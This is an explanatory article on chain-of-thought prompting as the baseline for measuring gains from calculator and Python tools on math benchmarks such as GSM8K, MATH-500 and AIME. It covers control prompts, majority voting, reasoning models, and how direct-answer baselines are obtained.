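# Chain-of-Thought Prompting as the Baseline for Tool-Augmented Mathematical Reasoning

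## The parts of the comparison: model, prompt, tool and test

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out the intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). A tool system connects a language model to an outside program, most often a calculator or a Python interpreter, that does the arithmetic. Researchers usually judge a tool system on mathematics problems, by how far its score exceeds that of a model using only chain of thought. The two runs can differ in more than the tool, however, so a higher score does not by itself show that the tool caused the improvement.

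### Language models, prompts and decoding

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. The model works on tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or a few digits. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, building the reply one token at a time. The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start.

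A model produces the digits after "8 × 12 =" the same way it produces any other word, with no guarantee that they are right. Each token also becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a wrong digit in the second line of a solution is part of the input when the model writes the third. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's models of the time often miscalculated and rarely recovered after a mistake.

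A zero-shot prompt contains the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the question, and the model tends to continue in the same pattern. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAL* that the examples do not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Wei and colleagues put eight examples before most of their arithmetic questions. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The direct-answer version of the prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Gao and colleagues write a direct example as a pair (x, y), a question and its answer, and a chain-of-thought example as a triple (x, t, y), where t is the written steps.

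Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples are not strictly necessary. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then gave the model its own text back, followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number that a program could read. Each zero-shot answer therefore took two calls to the model.

The software still has to choose a token from the model's probabilities, and the way it does this is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.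 If one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%, greedy decoding always takes the first, while sampling takes the second one time in five at temperature 1 and about one time in eight at temperature 0.7. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why researchers often write "temperature 0" for the greedy method.

Sampling makes it possible to use more computation on a question. Gao and colleagues ran their main tests greedily, then ran a second set with majority voting, in which they sampled 40 replies to each question at temperature 0.7 and took the most common answer. Voting changes the system's final answer and often improves it. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SKT instead has its model answer each question eight times and reports the average score, which only gives a steadier estimate of how well a single attempt does.

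### Calculators and Python interpreters

In one of the problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The question is how many cookies each person eats. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator for arithmetic. They trained the models on written solutions in which double angle brackets enclosed each calculation, so the models learned to write the brackets too. During a test, when a model wrote 4*2= inside the brackets, the software calculated the product and inserted 8 into the text instead of letting the model generate the answer. The model then continued from there. This step is known as a calculator call. If the calculator could not evaluate the expression, the software skipped it and the model generated the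 digits itself.

A Python interpreter is a program that runs code in the Python programming language and returns the output. It can do everything the calculator does, and it can also store values under names, repeat an operation thousands of times, or search through every case of a counting problem. For Beth's cookies a model might write:

```
batches = 4
dozens_per_batch = 2
people = 16
answer = batches * dozens_per_batch * 12 / people
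```

The interpreter returns 6. The model still had to convert a dozen to 12 and choose division for the sharing. If it had left out the 12, the interpreter would have returned 0.5, an accurate result of the wrong calculation. Gao and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which the model turns the problem into steps that a computer can run and the interpreter computes the answer.

The tools have grown since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform at ETH Zurich that tests models on mathematics. Since August 2026, MathArena has let every model it tests on final-answer research questions use a local computer with Python, scientific libraries and SageMath, a large mathematical software package. The computer has no internet access, because the questions come from public papers and a search could turn up the answers.

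### Accuracy and percentage points

Every question in the tests below has a final answer that a program can check, and the score is accuracy, the share of questions the system gets right. A gain is the accuracy of one condition minus that of another, in percentage points. A percentage increase is relative to the starting score, so it looks much larger when scores are low. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The smallest got 5.4% of the questions right and the largest 6.9%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. They report this as a 28% improvement over the smaller model's score.

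### The tests

The problem about Beth's cookies comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems written by paid contractors. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues, who commissioned the set, think a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. The test set has 1,319 problems, so each one changes the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

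The marking program checks only the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Researchers use different rules to find that number in the text of the reply. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) takes the last number in the reply. Kojima and colleagues took the first number after their closing phrase, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375, whereas under the last-number rule it would count as 376.

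The numbers in GSM8K are small, and half of them are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. In one GSM8K question, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound and spends $300. In the GSM-Hard version, the onions cost $409,201 a pound and the bill is $81,840,200. Both versions require the same reasoning (four bags of 50 pounds make 200 pounds, times the price) and are marked by the final number, so only the multiplication is harder in GSM-Hard.

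Hendrycks and colleagues built MATH from 12,500 American high-school competition problems, sorted into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. They set aside 5,000 for testing. In one problem, Tom owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look the same, and the others are red, green and blue. The task is to count the different groups of two that he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles (one group) or two marbles of different colours (six groups), so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty is in setting up the count. They also had university students try 20 of the problems by hand in an hour. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. No model they tested in 2021 scored above 6.9% on MATH.

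Answers in MATH can be fractions, formulas or matrices as well as whole numbers, which makes them harder to mark. Each solution puts its final answer in a box, using a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The marking program compares the model's boxed answer with the answer key, ignoring spaces and units and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Such programs still mark some correct answers wrong. The program in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares numerical values only when both answers are plain numbers, and it fails to recognise some expressions that are mathematically equal to the key.

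Many researchers now use only 500 of the MATH test problems, a set usually called MATH-500. The set comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which OpenAI researchers wanted more training problems than the 7,500 in MATH. They moved 4,500 test problems into their training set and kept the other 500 for evaluation. They picked the 500 at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels closely matches the full test. Each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

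The last test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for students who did very well in its earlier contests. Each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There have been two papers a year, AIME I and an alternate, AIME II, but the MAA has dropped the alternate for 2027. Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME II Solutions* works through the first question of this year's second paper. The task is to find the sum of the 10th terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that begin with 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The common difference d is positive because the terms rise, and it must divide both 24 − 4 = 20 and 34 − 4 = 30. It must therefore divide 10, so d is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The 10th term is 4 + 9d, which gives 13, 22, 49 and 94, and these add up to 178.

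AIME answers are easy to mark because each is an integer that either matches the key or doesn't, and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. However, the test is small. Researchers commonly pool the two exams from one year, as in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, but this still gives only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The median student answered 6 of 15 questions correctly on each of the two 2026 exams. The rules forbid calculators, so a model with a Python interpreter takes the exam under somewhat different conditions from the students.

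Most of these tests are now largely solved. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone has reached, that the test can no longer distinguish them. By their measure, nearly half of 60 widely used tests are saturated. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts GSM8K as saturated and finds ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in it, so even a flawless reasoner would lose some points. The strongest models also score near the top on MATH-500. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit MATH-500, though developers can have other reasons for omitting a score. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, lists both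 MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that frontier models score almost perfectly on AIME problems.

If a model already gets 98% of a test right with chain of thought, a tool can add at most two percentage points, however useful it is on harder problems. A large gain on such a test therefore requires an older or weaker model, or a baseline that scores below what the model can do.

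### What can differ between the two sides

The two sides of a comparison may use different models, or the same model with different training. Their prompts may contain different examples or instructions. One side may have a larger budget, such as more samples per question, longer replies or more calls to the model. The questions may differ, for instance if one side answers all of MATH and the other only the 500-question subset. The scoring may also differ in how the marking program finds the final answer and which forms of it count as correct. Dekoninck and colleagues report from running MathArena that prompts, limits on tool use and even failed connections to a model's servers can substantially change a score. Researchers can match the model, budget, questions and scoring exactly, but the prompt is harder to match because a model usually needs some instruction in how to call a tool.

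## What chain-of-thought prompting does and what it achieves on mathematics

A model that answers a question directly has to produce the final number in its first few tokens, whereas with chain of thought it can build on intermediate results. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, the model replied that 27 apples were left. When they included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

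### Eight worked examples

To build the prompt, one of the researchers wrote solutions to eight simple word problems, each a few short sentences ending with "The answer is" and a number. The test question follows these eight examples. The model then writes its steps and answer in the same form, and a program extracts the number after "The answer is".

The direct-answer prompt keeps the eight questions and the sentences that state the answers, so the two prompts differ only in the written steps. Wei and colleagues used these eight examples for four sets of word problems, including GSM8K, and did not tune the wording to raise the scores. They used greedy decoding and tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and two families of Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, in sizes from about 350 million weights to 540 billion (PaLM 540B). PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

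| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting helps only at around 100 billion weights, though their own PaLM 62B gained 20 points. Elsewhere in the paper they set a lower threshold, saying that it hurts most models under 10 billion. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and they often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a program could read. Some errors by mid-sized models were simpler. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

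The gain also depends on how many steps a problem takes. On word problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both standard and chain-of-thought prompting. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Before 2022, the best results on GSM8K came from training models on written solutions. Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 on thousands of them and reached 33%, or 55% with a verifier, a second model that picks the most promising of many attempts. PaLM 540B beat both scores with eight examples in its prompt and no extra training, although it was about three times the size of GPT-3.

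Wei and colleagues then examined 100 of LaMDA 137B's solutions to GSM8K problems, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones. Nearly all the right answers came from sound reasoning. Of the wrong solutions, 46% needed only a small repair, such as a corrected calculation or one missing step. The other 54% misread the problem or were incoherent. A calculator fixes only miscalculations, so it could not have corrected most of the wrong solutions.

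The first version of the paper, from January 2022, includes a problem that LaMDA answers incorrectly. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and pours the rest into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The question is how much water the resulting 24 litres contain. Wei and colleagues print LaMDA's solution, which subtracts 24 litres from 25 and gives 1 as the answer. The subtraction is correct but irrelevant to the question. The right answer is 15 litres, with six from the orange drink and nine from the pineapple.

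### Three control prompts

A worked solution contains an equation, makes the reply longer, and may also prompt the model to use facts it learned in training. Any of these could explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested each possibility by rewriting the solutions in the eight examples and running LaMDA 137B on GSM8K again. The model scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with chain of thought, averaged over five orderings of the examples.

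The equation-only prompt gives an equation and then the answer, without any words. The model scored only 5.4% with it, so chain of thought must do more than get the equation written down. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which adds a quarter of the minutes to the points and also gets the sum wrong. With chain of thought, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and then that the total is 9. The incorrect equation also equals 9, so a calculator would have produced the correct answer from it.

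On easier problems, writing only an equation worked nearly as well as chain of thought. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, the same model scored 29.5% with direct answers, 35.1% with equations and 36.7% with chain of thought. The written reasoning seems to matter most when a problem is hard to turn directly into an equation.

The filler prompt replaces the solution with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. The dots give the model extra tokens to compute over but no content to read back. The model scored 6.4% with this prompt, so extra length alone did not help. This control is a little weak, because the row of dots is shorter than a full written solution and the model had not been trained to use dots.

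In the last control, which puts the reasoning after the answer, the model scored 6.1%. It benefits from the steps only if it writes them before the answer. If the worked examples helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, the order would not matter much.

Accuracy also depends on who writes the examples. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight questions, and LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% with one set and 17.6% with the other. With a deliberately terse version, it scored 11.1%. All three scores beat direct answering, but they span 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points that chain of thought added with the original examples.

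### Several values for one score

Published scores for PaLM 540B on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting are 56.5%, 56.9%, 58.1% and 58.6%. Most of the spread comes from whether a calculator was used.

In the January 2022 version of their paper, Wei and colleagues describe this calculator as a Python program that recomputes every equation in the model's finished solution and carries each corrected result into the equations after it. For example, it changes "20 + 10 = 25, 25 + 5 = 30" to "20 + 10 = 30, 30 + 5 = 35". The correction raised LaMDA 137B's accuracy from 14.8% to 19.5%. That version had no PaLM results, but in a later one they report 56.9% for PaLM 540B without the calculator and 58.6% with it.

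In May 2022 two of the researchers, Wei and Zhou, summarised the work on Google's research blog in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022). They give the score as 58% and explain in a caption that it includes the calculator, because the GPT-3 systems they compare it with also had one. Kojima and colleagues cite the result as 58.1% in their introduction and as 56.9% in their table of results. The 58.1% agrees with the blog post, so it is probably the calculator score from an intermediate version of the paper. The remaining figure, 56.5%, comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples with greedy decoding. It differs from 56.9% by about five of the 1,319 questions.

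The figures around 58% therefore come from a system that uses a tool. Researchers who use one of them as the no-tool baseline understate the gain from their own tool by up to 1.7 points. The direct-answer score of 17.9% is unaffected because a bare answer contains no equation to correct.

### Prompting without examples

Kojima and colleagues did most of their tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and raised PaLM 540B's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. Eight worked examples took text-davinci-002 to 48.7%, so the single sentence produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the examples did. Combining the examples with the sentence gave 51.5%, while eight examples that gave only the answers, without the reasoning, gave 15.6%.

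The exact wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without any of them. "Let's think step by step" was the best, at 78.7%. "Let's think like a detective step by step" gave 70.3%, and "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. Sentences that did not encourage reasoning were no help, with "Don't think. Just feel." giving 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%.

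One weakness of worked examples is that they have to suit the test. When Kojima and colleagues took them from a multiple-choice quiz about everyday knowledge, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples. The plain instruction does not have to match the test, but it constrains the model less. Sometimes the model only rephrased the question, and at other times it reached the right answer, kept going, and changed it to a wrong one.

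The same model has scored 40.7%, 48.7% and 51.5% on the same set of questions with chain-of-thought prompting, and any of these scores could serve as the baseline for evaluating a tool.

### Majority voting

All the scores so far come from a single reply to each question. Wang and colleagues, who introduced majority voting, kept the eight worked examples but sampled 40 replies to each question and took the most common final answer. This raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

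Choosing the most common answer from many replies relies on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 16 of 40 replies, and the other 24 are spread over a dozen different numbers. Any single reply is more likely to be wrong than right, but the right answer is still the most common. The method fails when the model often makes the same mistake. If 20 of the 40 replies fail to convert dozens into units and reach the same wrong number, the method chooses that number.

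Larger models gained more. On GSM8K, UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%, LaMDA 137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole reply. Adjusting these probabilities for reply length gave 74.1%, practically the same as a plain vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions, so weighting the votes added little information.

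Voting also works without examples. Kojima and colleagues combined it with "Let's think step by step" and took PaLM 540B from 43.0% to 70.1%.

Voting requires 40 replies for each question instead of one. It also needs answers that a program can match against each other, so it suits numerical answers but does not carry over easily to proofs. For PaLM 540B on GSM8K, chain of thought added 39 points, and voting added another 17.9 with no tool and no change to the prompt, compared with 1.7 from the calculator.

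### Early results on competition problems

PaLM 540B scored 8.8% on the competition problems of MATH, not much above the 6.9% of the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021. In 2022 Google researchers trained the PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, about half from web pages containing formulas and half from scientific preprints, and named the result Minerva (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022). They kept the mathematical notation, which the usual cleaning of web text removes.

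Minerva could not use a calculator or any other tool. For MATH, the prompt contained four worked examples, and the model wrote a solution of up to 512 tokens. The marking program used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to compare the final answer with the answer key, so it counted 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same answer.

| Model | MATH, one reply | MATH, voting | GSM8K, one reply | GSM8K, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
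| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | – | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

The extra training nearly quadrupled the score on MATH but added only 2.3 points on GSM8K. Competition problems often depend on knowing a formula, whereas word problems about drinks or wire need little notation. Lewkowycz and colleagues reproduce a question from the entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The whole numbers from 1 to n have a variance of 10, the first m even numbers have a variance of 16, and the task is to find m + n. Minerva 540B produced the formulas for the two variances, (n² − 1)/12 and (m² − 1)/3. These give n² = 121 and m² = 49, so n = 11, m = 7 and the sum is 18. The remaining arithmetic is simple, and a calculator would not have supplied the formulas.

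Voting then raised the largest model's MATH score by 16.7 points, using 64 replies per problem (the smaller models used 256). Better training and more computation together took the same 540-billion-parameter architecture from 8.8% to 50.3% without any tool. A tool system would have looked far more impressive compared with PaLM's 8.8% than with Minerva's 50.3%.

### Where chain of thought helps

By 2024 researchers were using chain of thought for almost every kind of question. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined where it made a difference. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total.

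Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. Some of the other tasks that did improve were also mathematical. One spatial-reasoning test, for instance, mostly requires the model to count steps.

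The average gain of 12.3 points is much smaller than the 39 points PaLM 540B gained on GSM8K, but it covers tasks from school arithmetic to physics and models of all sizes. In their own experiments with 14 models on 20 sets of questions, Sprague and colleagues measured gains as high as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

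Sprague and colleagues point out that even these comparisons are not quite fair, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer. A fairer test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts. They also found that a chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out calculations, which an outside solver does better.

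### From prompted to trained chain of thought

In 2022 a model usually answered directly unless the prompt led it to do otherwise. Developers have since trained models to write out steps unasked. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 already did so by default on reasoning problems. One method is to fine-tune a model (continue its training) on many worked solutions, much as Cobbe and colleagues did with GPT-3 in 2021. Developers can also train a much smaller model on a large model's solutions, which is called distillation. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, this kind of training has steadily lowered the model size at which chain of thought starts to work.

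Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before every answer without being prompted to, often with false starts and checks. Developers typically train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with known answers and the training makes the kinds of attempts that reached the correct answer more likely.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much prompting still helps three models of 7 to 8 billion weights that have not gone through this last step. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong mathematical training, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without it. Each model answered the GSM8K problems in several ways. The table's last column gives the best score with worked examples drawn at random from the GSM8K training problems, averaged over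 ten draws.

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral and Qwen2.5 wrote out their steps without being told to, and the instruction added only 2.3 points for each. Llama 3.1 still gained 14.1 points. The orange-drink problem that LaMDA got wrong shows the difference. Given only the question, Mathstral worked through the two drinks and got 15 litres. Llama 3.1 began its reply with "16 liters", reached 15 halfway through its explanation, and then went back to a wrong answer.

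Worked examples, which were the whole method in 2022, lowered the scores of Mathstral and Qwen2.5. Mathstral scored nearly 10 points lower with examples than with the question alone. Qwen2.5 lost less than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. Their text gives 83.4% as its best score with examples, but their table lists 87.6%, only a point below its score with the question alone. They attribute the losses to style, because a model that copies the format of someone else's solutions gives up its own. An additional experiment partly supports this. When the examples were solutions the model itself had written, most of the loss disappeared. Mathstral scored up to 85.5%, still just under the 86.1% it reached with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, while Qwen2.5 scored up to 91.6%, slightly above the 90.9% it reached with that prompt.

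A tool system built on Mathstral that scored 86% on GSM8K would show a 12-point gain over the few-shot prompt with worked examples but no gain over "Let's think step by step". Pushkin and colleagues warn that developers still report few-shot scores as the standard baseline for new models, which makes new methods look better than they are.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also reports that, for Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and all 5,000 MATH test problems, worked examples do not improve on a plain instruction to reason step by step and serve mainly to set the format of the answer. Longer reasoning is not always better. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses prompts ranging from "Solve the math problem." to a request to explain every step, check it and then check it again. Qwen2.5 7B made the fewest errors on GSM8K and MATH-500 when its reasoning was of medium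 length.

Reasoning models write out their steps without being told to, so the chain-of-thought instruction is now largely a formality for them. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) tests reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 with the prompt "Please reason step by step", plus a request to put the final answer in a box, and labels this zero-shot chain of thought. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the same words for AIME problems. The request for a box still matters because the marking program uses the box to find the answer.

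The gain from chain of thought has become harder to measure, because a fair comparison needs a model that answers without reasoning first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models. The most accurate was a commercial model with its reasoning mode turned off. Chain of thought raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer immediately. The makers of flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off.

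## The direct answer that chain-of-thought gains are measured against

The gain from chain of thought is the accuracy with written steps minus the accuracy of a direct answer, so it depends on how well the model answers directly. PaLM 540B gained 39 points on GSM8K partly because it scored only 17.9% without steps. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) shows with logic questions that leaving the steps out of the prompt no longer guarantees a direct answer. Given the same plain prompt, models from December 2023 usually wrote just "True" or "False", while models from 2024 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens.

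### Two ways to get a direct answer

Ariel and colleagues checked how earlier researchers had obtained their direct answers. In 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning. Some prompts asked for only the final answer, some showed examples with answers but no steps, and some gave only the question. This is the requested baseline. If the model reasons anyway, the baseline already includes part of the effect the researchers want to measure, as in a drug trial where some of the control group take the drug.

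For the forced baseline, Ariel and colleagues start the model's reply with the opening of a LaTeX answer box, so the next thing the model writes should be the answer. They limit it to 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning.

One MATH-500 question asks what Remmy should multiply 10 by instead of dividing it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. When prompted with "Give only the final answer, without any working", Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, still wrote 84 tokens, explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and answered correctly. In the forced condition it put 10 × 3/2 in the box, which is wrong. With chain of thought it used 218 tokens and was right again. On this question, chain of thought therefore improves on the forced answer but not on the requested one.

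The main experiment used 29 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with up to 35 billion weights each. Each model answered all of GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Because small changes in a prompt can shift accuracy, Ariel and colleagues ran every condition with 24 randomly drawn templates, which differed in wording and layout, and averaged the gains. They held back a fourth test, HotpotQA, to check their findings afterwards; its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, the biggest with 675 billion weights, and on Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off.

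### Reasoning in requested answers

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. The share of a model's requested answers that are long, which they call w, averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

The wording of the request had a large effect on answer length. Every answer on GSM8K was long when the prompt did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy, averaged over the models, stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% for every wording.

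Examples suppressed reasoning much better than instructions did. Placing five questions with bare answers before the real one cut the average w on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy with these examples was 5.7 points lower than the requested baseline but 2.9 points higher than the forced baseline. The examples probably helped a little in themselves but also stopped the models from reasoning. Wei and colleagues used eight such examples in 2022, so their direct answers probably involved less reasoning than those a modern model gives when asked to answer directly.

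A long answer does not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 requested answers without knowing which model had written them or what the correct answers were. At most 1% of the short answers contained a step towards the answer, compared with 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. The judgements look reliable, since Claude agreed with two human raters on 84% and 85% of a sample, and the humans agreed with each other on 82%.

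Long answers were also more accurate than forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, the long answers scored 38.0%, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain of thought. Models tended to write more on harder questions, where reasoning helps more.

Switching off a model's reasoning mode does not always stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with their reasoning modes off or at the lowest setting. On GSM8K and MATH, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still included reasoning in 99.9% of its replies. They then added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." For the five models whose mode can be fully disabled, the share of replies containing only an answer rose from almost zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 points.

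In one question, the task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Although the instruction was to give only the answer, Qwen3-32B wrote out the calculation with Pythagoras' theorem and got 50. When the same question came with four options, it replied with just the letter. Bare answers seem easier to get when a model can pick from a list. This is a problem for mathematics tests, where the model usually has to work out the number.

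### The corrected gain

Ariel and colleagues found a simple way to estimate how much spontaneous reasoning shrinks a gain. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

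C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The left side is the gain over the requested baseline. The right side, called the corrected gain, is the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by the share of short answers. A model that never writes a long answer keeps its whole gain over the forced baseline, while one that always does appears to gain nothing.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points over requested direct answers and 16.0 over forced ones on the 398 MATH-500 questions under eight of the templates. When asked for a direct answer, it still answered 79% of the questions at length, so the corrected gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points. This is close to the measured 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). Claude read 80 of the model's long mathematics answers and found reasoning in every one.

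The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. Across the 29 models, long answers were less accurate than chain of thought (see the MATH-500 figures above), and short answers scored 24.3%, compared with 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

### Models that change places

Spontaneous reasoning shrinks some models' measured gains from chain of thought more than others', so it also changes which models appear to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of 29 models in all 406 possible pairs. Switching from the requested to the forced baseline changed which model gained more in 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the template while keeping the requested baseline did so in only about 6% of pairs on GSM8K and 4% on MATH-500.

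Two of the larger models swap places on MATH-500:

| Model | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested (points) | Gain over forced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 71.6% | 56.6% | 97.0% | 25.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.3% | 55.9% | 93.3% | 47.0 | 37.4 |

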